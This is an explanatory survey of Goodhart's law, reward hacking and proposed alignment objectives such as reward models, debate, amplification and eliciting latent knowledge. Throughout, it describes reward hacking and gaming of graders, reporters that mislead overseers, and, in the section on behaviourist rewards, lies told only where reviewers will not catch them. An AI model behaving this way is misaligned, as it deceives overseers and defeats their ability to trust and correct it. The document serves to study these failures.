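An objective's errors are seldom independent of the true value it is meant to measure. For example, a reward model may make most of its mistakes on bad answers because it saw few of them in training. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) dropped the assumption of independence and defined four outcomes.

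| Outcome | What happens as the search demands higher proxy scores |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays informative, and the true value approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The proxy stops distinguishing between the remaining candidates, but the true value still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The true value stays below some limit short of its maximum |
| Strong | The true value falls to its minimum |

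The normal case in the previous table is harmless. Among candidates with very high proxy scores, the score barely correlates with the true value, but nearly all of these candidates are excellent.

For normal variables, dependence changes how much of the gain is real. If the true value has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c, the real share is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If the true value has variance a = 2, the error has variance b = 1 and their covariance c is zero, two thirds of the gain is real. This rises to three quarters if c is −0.5, because good candidates then tend to have errors that lower their scores, so a high score is stronger evidence of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true value varies more than the error. Without that assumption, the share can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −¼, so selecting harder for the proxy steadily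 lowers the true value, even though neither the value nor the error is heavy-tailed.

The heavy-tailed example produces the strong form. The true value is never negative, and large errors tend to occur where it is small. When the search accepts only proxy scores above m, the average true value is roughly 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b now means a lighter tail. At m = 10, this gives 1/100 if b is 3 and 1/10,000 if b is 5. A lighter tail makes the result worse here, which is the opposite of what the independent case would suggest.

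Kwa and colleagues give another example of an error that averages zero at every level of true value but still does harm. Suppose true values are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the proxy is exactly right about every candidate more than one unit from the average. For candidates closer to the average, it adds a normally distributed error with a variance of 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with large positive errors, and the average true value of high scorers falls to zero.

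### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, measured how optimising a reward model affects the true reward. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

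To measure how far optimisation had moved the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives answer x with probability Q(x) and the new one gives it with probability P(x), the divergence is

KL = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)), summed over all answers x

Picking the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

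The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL, two curves fitted the results:

best of n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and the training method. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the first curve peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

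Larger proxy models and more data both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise any sooner. A KL penalty worked only like stopping early, since it did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. This last result might depend on the experiment's settings.

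Independent normal noise alone cannot make the gold score fall, because part of every gain in the proxy score would still be real. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, as optimisation moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, so they suspect that the errors depend on the true value. Their evidence is limited because they could not search all possible answers, and OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails than the two they tested.

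The curve for reinforcement learning also describes other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to results from methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, judging the answers by how often GPT-4 preferred them to human-written ones. The curve had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

Collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model helps, but less each time. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same distance d into k rounds adds β · d · log k to the final score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

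Reward models that grade each step of an argument have the same problem. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), language models trained with such graders reached nearly perfect scores while the accuracy of their answers stagnated. Part of the gain in score came from changes in style.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clear law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from the best-of-n model. Suppose that answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, that a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt, and that nobody chose the comparisons with knowledge of the rewards. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, no method can gain more than

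σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part about data holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. A method can therefore do no better than choose the best of those 2pM, and the best of n normal variables is at most about √(2 · log n) standard deviations above the average. Aouad and colleagues also construct a data set and a proxy that reach this limit to within a constant factor.

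The gain grows very slowly. If it is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. The law also suggests optimising until K is about log(pM). Because the KL for best-of-n grows roughly like log n, a developer with twice as many comparisons can choose among about twice as many answers.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, against 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so this result alone barely distinguishes the two logarithmic forms, but √log M fit the larger proxies better. The general pattern held even when noise reversed a third of the labels.

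A developer could get the peak gain only by stopping at exactly the right moment, which the researchers found by looking at the gold score. Both studies also use a reward model as the truth, so they don't measure any difference between its scores and what people want.

### Penalising distance from the original model

Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, β times the KL from the original model, to keep the new model in the range where the reward model is reliable. (This β is unrelated to the one in Gao's curves.) Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed. For any target, however high, some policy then reaches that average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

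Suppose the original model's chance of producing an answer with reward above t is 1/t³, so one answer in a billion has reward above 1,000. A new policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises average reward by about 10 points or more, but its KL divergence from the original model is only 0.15 nats, less than the 0.19 nats for picking the better of two answers. If the policy instead gives answers with reward above a million once in 100,000 times, it achieves the same gain with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with variance 1, the same gain would require at least 50 nats.

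If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy cannot be much better than the original model, because the two hardly differ. The reward therefore rises sharply while the true value barely changes. But if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

These theorems show that bad policies with high rewards exist, but training may not find them. When Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring strings of text in one reward model, using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Bounding the reward would also prevent the problem, but it can distort the goal. A stock-trading system with bounded rewards might receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

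A close fit in training also doesn't guarantee a good result. For example, a reward model might score 999,999 of every million answers from the original model correctly, but give the remaining one, which is worthless, a score of 1,000 instead of 0. Its average error would be only 0.001, yet a thorough search for the highest-scoring answer would pick the worthless one.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states the base policy visits and the actions it takes. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy does worse than the base policy by the true reward. In the paper's traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the goal is short journey times for everyone.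 Average speed is a good proxy while people drive normally. But when the self-driving cars are optimised for average speed, they block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Their remedy limits how often the new policy does things the base policy rarely does. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

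true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's states and actions differ from the base policy's. It is calculated from the ratio of how often the new policy visits each state-action pair to how often the base policy does. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1. If the new policy does only half of what the base policy does, each thing twice as often, the ratio is always 2 and χ² is 1.

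Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound applies only if the base policy has some chance of doing everything the new policy does.

The χ² penalty grows much faster than the usual KL penalty for unusual behaviour. An action that becomes 1,000 times as common adds about 1,000 to the average used for χ², but only the logarithm of that, about 7, to the one used for KL. The χ² penalty also covers the situations a system reaches, whereas the usual penalty covers only the actions it takes in each. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changed the actions but moved patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

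The table gives the median true reward in five experiments, where higher is better. In the tomato example, the proxy rewards a robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered. In the pandemic example, the proxy ignores the political damage some decisions cause.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Usual KL penalty | χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
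| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

In every task, optimising the proxy alone did much worse than no optimisation, while adding the χ² penalty did better than no optimisation. The size of the improvement varied widely. With the penalty, the blood-sugar policy came close to one trained on the true reward, but the pandemic policy achieved little of the possible gain. The table shows results at the best strength for each penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify because their simulations include the true reward. Designers without the true reward would have to estimate r.

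### Rewards that never disagree

A stricter requirement is that no search could exploit the proxy. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. If a proxy and the true reward are unhackable, switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

Their house-cleaning example from section 1, where the owner values each of three rooms at 1, becomes safe if the proxy counts the bedroom as well as the attic. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, no plan scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, because the kitchen, which the proxy leaves out, is worth no more than either room it counts.

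Now suppose the robot can choose actions at random. One policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, which scores 1 on both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, which scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The theorem assumes Markov rewards and finitely many states and actions.

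The proof uses the fact from section 5 that total reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If a policy can choose actions at random, a designer can shift these frequencies slightly in any possible direction. Unless exactly the same shifts raise both rewards, some shift raises one and lowers the other. This holds even among policies that score nearly the best on the proxy, and among those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still leave room for such shifts.

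For a finite set of policies, by contrast, a safe proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, as long as the policies don't all behave identically. You can find one by gradually changing the true reward into one that ranks some policies in the opposite order. Two policies must tie before they swap places in the ranking, and the reward at the first tie is safe because it hasn't yet reversed the order of any pair.

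Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if they disagree only about policies that no search would find. It also treats both directions of disagreement alike, although behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value is usually harmless. For example, it hardly matters that the reward for a robot learning to wash dishes would undervalue a solution to climate change, because the robot is unlikely to find one.

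### What the objective leaves out

In the house with three rooms, leaving the kitchen out of the objective did not make the robot dirty it. Often, though, a system can improve what the objective measures by taking resources from what the objective omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this must cause harm.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, which the paper models by capping the sum of the squares of the four levels at 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and the quality of engagement.

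Suppose the four levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a true value of 16, and cannot fall below zero. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, all four levels reach 5 and the true value rises to 20. But the proxy can still improve, so the system continues until the levels are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The true value is then 14.1, less than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general theorem assumes that more of each attribute is always better and always uses up more of a limited resource. It also assumes, roughly, that going far enough in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or undesirable. Under these assumptions, optimising any proxy that omits at least one attribute eventually pushes utility below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough for that level. The second assumption holds, for example, when each attribute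 brings diminishing returns and the amount of the resource used by each extra unit does not approach zero. The theorem needs this assumption because, without it, optimising some incomplete proxy could follow a path that keeps returning to good worlds.

The theorem is compatible with the version of section 6's toy model in which leaving autonomy out of the objective did almost no harm, because autonomy could not fall below zero there. The theorem applies when an omitted good can become much worse than merely absent, as when a neglected community turns to harassment.

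An objective can also do harm by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that slightly rewarding a means as if it were an end can cause severe misalignment. For example, a cleaning robot might earn 100 points for each office it cleans and take about 1,000 steps to clean one, so cleaning earns about 0.1 points per step. The robot must charge its battery to work, so its designers add 5 points for each step on the charger. As a result, the robot never leaves the charger.

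### When a wrong objective is good enough

Imperfect objectives can still work. In the benign case, developers can optimise as hard as they like. Even with the heavy-tailed error in the first table, a company that stops at 100 candidates gets an answer 1.3 standard deviations better than average, whereas one that goes on to a million gets almost no improvement. *Embedded Agency* makes a similar point about extremal Goodhart, which affects extreme outputs but not typical ones.

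It is hard to know when to stop optimising, because the proxy score keeps rising after the true value has started to fall. Developers can have people judge a sample of outputs during training, or use a law such as Aouad and colleagues' to set a limit in advance. Both methods are easier to apply to a chatbot's answers than to actions whose effects take years to appear.

Developers can also restrict which policies they compare. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a guarantee that covers only a trusted reference policy and the policy that scores highest on the repaired proxy. If the proxy and the true reward do not rank these two policies in opposite orders, choosing the one with the higher proxy score cannot lower the true reward. This guarantee is much weaker than one covering all policies, but it may be all that developers need to decide whether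 to replace one system with another.

Training on the wrong objective sometimes works better than training on the right one. Autor and colleagues found this with a network trained on chest X-rays (section 4) and with a different kind of network that sorted everyday images. In both experiments they applied the correct priorities after training, so they still needed to know what those priorities were.

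One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer for missing attributes is to stop the system from changing anything its objective omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the website example this would be safe but useless, because revenue and engagement can grow only at the expense of the two omitted attributes. It is also hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

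Their other remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the time. On the website, those are revenue and engagement at first, because they are scarce. Once all four levels reach 5, no shift of attention is worth making, so the designers should stop. This works if the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to notice and respond. They must also still be able to change its objective, which a system maximising the old one may have reason to prevent.

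## Which objectives have been proposed, and what would a perfect score on them produce?

In Section 7, we assumed that developers already had an objective with some errors in it. Researchers have proposed several ways to obtain an objective, which differ in what they score and who judges. It also helps to ask how a system with a perfect score would behave, because a stronger search brings a system closer to that behaviour.

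### Human judgement, learned from comparisons

Reward models of the kind that Leike and colleagues proposed usually learn from people's choices between two answers. In the Bradley–Terry model from section 5, these choices depend only on the gap between the two rewards. Suppose 100 people compare a cautious, correct answer to a medical question with a confident, wrong one, and 73 prefer the wrong one. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. The best-fitting reward model therefore gives the wrong answer one point more, since

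1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73

The margin of error on this gap is about 0.44 points with 100 comparisons, and about 0.04 with 10,000 comparisons and the same split. More data reduces the uncertainty, but the reward model still scores the wrong answer higher because the formula uses only people's choices.

A policy with a perfect score always gives the confident answer, although 27 people preferred the other one. With the usual KL penalty, the best policy sometimes gives the other answer too. If the original model gave both answers equally often and the penalty has weight β, the best policy gives the confident answer e^(1/β) times as often as the other. That is 2.7 times as often when β is 1, but about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1.

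Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) discusses training a language model to tell the truth by labeling its answers right or wrong. Asked what happens if you break a mirror, a model may answer "seven years of bad luck", because texts about broken mirrors often continue that way. Its trainers can mark this answer wrong and "nothing" right, and do the same for many other questions. But if they label 1,000 answers and make one mistake, a model that always tells the truth matches 999 labels, while a model that says whatever the trainers believe matches all 1,000. If they make no mistakes, the two models score the same.

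A system could also win approval by influencing its raters. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls it a real technical problem to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good. The researcher wants an AI to aim for what the user would eventually judge to be better, without steering that judgement.

### Treating the objective as evidence

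In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which a system treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence about what they want. The designers had certain situations in mind when they chose it, so it is much weaker evidence about other situations. If R̃ is the written reward, R is a possible true reward and E is the training environment, then

P(R | R̃, E) ∝ P(R̃ | R, E) · P(R)

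The first factor on the right is large if a system that followed R̃ in E would do well by R.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot whose designers planned for grass and dirt paths but not for lava. The written reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that took it literally would drive straight in. The training environment had no lava either, so the designers' choice of reward is no evidence about lava, and the robot has to rely on its prior beliefs. Suppose it believes there is a 90% chance that lava is harmless and a 10% chance that crossing it would lose 100 points, while a detour would lose 5 points. Crossing would then lose 10 points on average, so the robot takes the detour.

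This method helps when designers forget to account for something that is absent from training, but not when their reward already produces bad behaviour there, because it assumes the reward works well in training. If a cleaning robot can earn points in the training office by tipping out its bin, the method treats this as evidence that the designers want the bin tipped out. A very cautious robot might also refuse to cross an unfamiliar carpet.

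Assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, build uncertainty about what a person wants into the objective. The person and the machine share one reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from the person's behaviour. By definition, a machine with a perfect score satisfies the person's wishes as well as its information allows.

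Such a machine can have a reason to let people stop it. Suppose an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Asking first is worth 7, because the person permits the action only if it is good. Even if the person gives the wrong reply 10% of the time, asking is worth 5.7. But if the machine becomes 99.9% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.97 and asking this person is worth only 8.99, so it stops asking.

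Whether the machine should stop depends on whether its confidence is justified. Engineers cannot write the person's true reward into the program, so they write a prior over possible rewards and an assumption about how people's behaviour reflects what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in section 6 implies that watching people cannot confirm that assumption. If the prior assigns the true reward zero probability, more evidence can make the machine confident in a wrong one.

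### Written standards, applied by a model

Developers also write down what they want in ordinary language and have a language model apply it. One form is a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), doctors wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and a model grades other models' answers against them. Software can also help write rubrics. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) mentions a tool called Docent that turns vague descriptions of behaviour into rubrics.

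A constitution or specification covers a model's behaviour more generally. In a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles. A model then uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and these choices replace some of the human choices used to train a reward model. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) describes the reward for current language models as a specification or constitution that another model interprets.

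The objective therefore consists of both the written principles and the grader's interpretation of them. Suppose the principles require a model to be helpful and avoid harm, and someone asks how much paracetamol is dangerous. One grader might reward a clear number as safety information, while another might penalise it because the person could be planning an overdose. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) points out that written principles can guide a model only if it already understands words like "helpful" and "harmless". Models learn such words from human text, which made this approach practical.

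A response gets a perfect score on a rubric when the grader judges that it meets every criterion. Suppose a rubric for answering complaints about late parcels gives 4 points for an apology, 3 for explaining the delay and 3 for offering a remedy. A reply that apologizes, invents an explanation and promises a refund the company does not offer gets all 10. The designers can add a criterion that the reply must contain nothing false, but the grader cannot apply it without knowing why the parcel was late.

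Model graders are cheap and consistent, but they may repeat the same mistakes. If five people each misjudge an answer 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. If five copies of a model have the same error rate but all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly warns that the outputs of AI systems doing alignment research may be more correlated than those of people, because the systems share weights, data and training methods.

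### Imitation, approval and debate

None of these objectives works well if the judge cannot tell good work from bad. For tasks that no person could judge alone, OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* proposes specifying the task by showing how to split it into simpler ones, instead of supplying labels or a reward function.

In the version that Hubinger calls imitative amplification, a person answers a question with the help of a model M. Write Amp(M) for this combination. Training makes M imitate Amp(M), the person then works with the improved model, and the process repeats. Perfect training would end with a model that answers exactly as a person consulting that model would:

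M = Amp(M)

Christiano calls this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It amounts to an enormous tree of people who ask each other questions. Suppose the first model imitates a person working alone, and each later round trains a new model to imitate a person who asks the previous model three questions. After ten such rounds, the model imitates a tree of 88,573 people, without anyone having to assemble them.

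Hubinger argued in early 2020 that imitation has an advantage over two rival objectives because we know its optimum. That optimum is a tree made up entirely of people, whom designers can choose and instruct, so he thought there was a strong case that it would be aligned.

Commenters were less sure. One pointed out that human society also consists of people, yet often does things that no sensible individual would choose to do. A misleading argument that can corrupt whoever reads it might also spread from one person to the rest of the tree. Designers could protect people by showing each of them only a little text at a time, but Hubinger doubted that such a tree could do much. Another commenter observed that a tree whose members are instructed to answer only simple arithmetic questions is trivially safe, so safety means little without some level of ability. Hubinger agreed, and said that a tree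 of carefully instructed people was more likely to be too weak than misaligned.

Imitation can also go wrong when the model's score is less than perfect. Christiano worried that the person and model together might become too capable for the model in training to copy. A close imitation can then be worse than a simpler approach. For example, a weak chess player who copies a grandmaster's sacrifice may lose because they cannot find the moves that should follow it.

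The first rival objective is approval, which scores the model's answer by how much a person, again with the model's help, approves of it. As one commenter explains in *don't understand how imitation+RL brings Amplification closer to Debate*, the model typically offers two answers, and the person asks it further questions to decide which is better. The person judges the answers to those questions in the same way. At the optimum, the people in the tree now have models between them, and those models say whatever will win approval. Hubinger thought this unsafe if anyone can game human approval. People could write their own answer first and then rate how close the model's answer comes, but he suspected that reading the model's answer would change their rating.

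William Saunders questioned the contrast between imitation and approval in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019). If the person being imitated can use any method, including trying every possible answer and giving the one the overseer rates highest, then a perfect imitator gives the most approved answer, just like a model trained on approval. Wei Dai replied in a comment that if the overseer searches only a little, for safety, an imitator should copy that limited search. Saunders answered that such a limit might be hard to set without making the system much less capable, and that someone still has to work out which limited searches are safe.

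Wei Dai then raised a problem for approval. Suppose one answer in a million fools the overseer. A training run that samples ten million answers will include about ten of these, and each one will make the model more likely to repeat it. Saunders agreed and thought the problem affected imitation too. He hoped the overseer could examine each new answer more thoroughly as training went on, or reject many good answers to avoid accepting bad ones, but nobody had shown that either would work.

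In reply to Hubinger, Saunders suggested restricting approval and debate as well, for instance by allowing only sentences from a library that people had written in advance. He agreed that imitation is probably safer for problems it can solve without searching, but worried that many problems need a search.

The other alternative is debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes the basic version, in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and receive rewards based on a human's judgment of the debate. A judge who could never check a thousand-step argument may be able to check the one step that the opponent attacks, and if this makes honest arguments win, training rewards honesty.

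Nobody knows whether true or false claims would win a debate between optimal players. Hubinger argued that some false claims are easier to defend than true ones, because they offer fewer points to attack or sound more persuasive. To know that debate is aligned at its optimum, researchers would have to understand superhuman play in a game where a move can be any text.

Some disputes also are not about a single bad step. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Suppose each of twenty studies, taken alone, would multiply the odds of a claim by four. If the studies are independent, together they multiply the odds by about a trillion. If they all rely on the same data, together they multiply them by only four. Two debaters could agree about what every study found and still leave the judge unable to choose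 between these figures.

The same objection applies to recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018 and in which people train simpler systems to help them evaluate more complex ones. To judge a computer chip design, for example, a person might use systems that estimate its speed, check how hot it gets and look for security flaws. The result still depends on how well the person combines these systems' reports.

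### Getting a model to report what it knows

Someone who cannot judge a plan might ask the AI about it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine whether training can make its answers honest. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence of actions, and picks a sequence whose predicted video people would rate highly. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake can look as good on video as one that protects the real diamond.

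To predict a misleading video, the AI must somehow represent what really happens in the vault. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output, called a reporter, which uses the AI's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

Two different reporters get the same loss in this training. The "direct translator" translates what the AI's internal state implies about the diamond into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. In the simple cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers. They give different answers only when the AI has a plan that would fool people, which is when an honest answer matters most. A perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee honesty, and if the training labels contain mistakes, the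 human simulator scores better.

The table lists three attempts to favour the direct translator. Astral Codex Ten explains the first two, among others, and the third comes from ARC's *ELK prize results*.

| Proposed remedy | How a dishonest reporter can still do well |
|---|---|
| A clever operator fools the observers on purpose and labels the cases according to what she knows | It simulates the operator instead, and misleads people only about tricks that she would never think of |
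| Prefer simpler reporters | If the AI represents the vault as individual atoms, finding the diamond in that representation may be more complicated than simulating a person |
| Reward answers that vary with the AI's internal state | It uses that state like a roll of the dice, to choose among the situations a person would consider possible |

Researchers could also alter how the AI represents the world and penalise reporters whose answers stay the same. A fake translator of Chinese might be caught in a similar way, by giving them a recording in Japanese and seeing whether they translate it just as fluently. According to Astral Codex Ten, the 2021 report discusses about a dozen strategies and finds none entirely satisfactory.

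These counterexamples show only that a strategy could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. In 2021, they hoped to make significant progress within a year.

ARC's later work relies less on a model's answers. The ARC researcher quoted earlier describes a plan to estimate from a model's internal workings how often it would do something catastrophic, and then train the model to lower that estimate. This could account for rare failures that ordinary testing is likely to miss. If a model fails on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. But a model with a perfect score could still act catastrophically if the estimate were wrong. The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes as good or bad. The researcher, who considers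 this function the most neglected part of the agenda, says ARC has spent very little time on it recently.

### Goals defined in mathematics

A few researchers have tried to write such a function. In a proposal called question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), a user opens a file containing a question, thinks for a fixed time, and saves an answer. This happens only once, and the AI's goal depends on what the user would have answered if the file had contained a different question, such as which of two possible worlds is better. Leake and Persson set out the mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*.

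An AI with a perfect score would pursue whatever goal the user's answers define. This avoids the problem of raters who reward whatever impresses them, because the AI cannot change how the user would have answered in the past. But it gives that user enormous power, since the AI would make diamonds if the user cared only about diamonds.

The question and the answer are hard to identify because, to a mathematical definition, a file on a computer is just a pattern somewhere in the world. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* proposes a function that splits a world into a piece of data and everything else, so that the data can be replaced. Most ways of splitting the world produce garbage, and the hope is that the correct ones stand out. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 ways are correct and lead to the same answer, while the other 990 each lead to a different one. The correct answer then has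 ten times the weight of any other. But if 20 of the wrong ways lead to the same answer, that answer outweighs the correct one. The definition also has to pick out our world from all possible ones, and a search through every possible program could run into the malign programs described in section 4.

In *A robust pointer to human values*, Green, Gurkenglas and colleagues describe the Universal Alignment Test, in which imaginary simulators, rather than the user, judge the AI. Suppose a civilisation can simulate worlds like ours but has not solved alignment. It might run simulations to see how different AI designs treat their creators, then give control of its own universe to a design that treats them well. If we built an AI whose only goal was for an AI with similar goals to gain control of the universe one level up, where any simulators would live, its best strategy might be to treat us well,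 because we appear to be its creators. The simulators need not share our values, since they want an AI that serves whoever made it.

The AI does not have to think that it is probably in a simulation. If p is the probability that simulators exist and q is the chance of winning control if they do, the value of a plan is

p · q + (1 − p) · 0

As long as p is above zero and does not depend on the plan, only q affects which plan is best. The drawback is that the AI's behaviour then depends entirely on a set of worlds that may be extremely unlikely.

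Those worlds might also contain hostile simulators. In an earlier version, the AI's only goal was to exist one level up. A superintelligence there could commit to creating the AI if and only if the AI first built a paperclip maximiser in our world. Green and colleagues call this acausal bribery, because the two sides never communicate and each has to predict what the other will do. To make the briber give up more, they changed the goal to control of a universe at least as large as ours appears to be. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected that if the design serves its creators, a hostile superintelligence that created the AI could safely give it control of that universe. Green and colleagues reply that accepting such a bribe would show that the AI does not reliably serve its creators.

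The proposal still has no mathematical definition of "one level up" or "control over resources". Buck Shlegeris, who commented on an earlier version, thought the main reason it would probably fail was that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact utility function, which is a problem for QACI too. Even plex, who had the original idea, wrote that "there are so many ways this could go wrong". The group was still trying to fix a bribery problem when it decided to merge the project with QACI.

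### Rewards modelled on human instincts

Steven Byrnes, who studies both AI safety and the brain, thinks researchers have considered too narrow a range of rewards. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), he notes that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. Yet a program that learns board games would become very good at losing if the sign of its reward were reversed.

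Byrnes objects to "behaviourist" rewards, which depend only on actions and other things visible from outside. Such a reward can penalize a lie only if it is caught. Suppose a system gains 1 point for each lie and loses 10 if it is caught. If reviewers catch a random 20% of lies, the system loses 1 point per lie on average. But a system that can predict which lies they will catch can tell only the others and gain a point for each. In the companion post, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that nearly all rewards in the research literature are behaviourist and will eventually produce AI that only pretends to cooperate.

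His alternative is to study how the human brain makes people kind and law-abiding, at least sometimes. He thinks some of the brain's rewards depend on thoughts. Someone can feel proud just from imagining that a friend would approve, or feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering. These rewards still work when nobody is watching. A similar reward in an AI would have to depend on the system's thoughts, so designers would need some way to read them.

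It is unclear what a perfect score on such a reward would produce. If imagined approval is rewarding, a perfect scorer might spend all its time imagining it. Byrnes points out that people often avoid addictive drugs even though they would be rewarding, and that some take medicine to make alcohol less rewarding. The human example may therefore depend partly on people not maximising their rewards. He discusses a related dilemma for AI. If training fits a system's desires too closely to the reward, the system exploits the reward's errors, but if training stops shaping those desires too early, they may not be what the designers intended.

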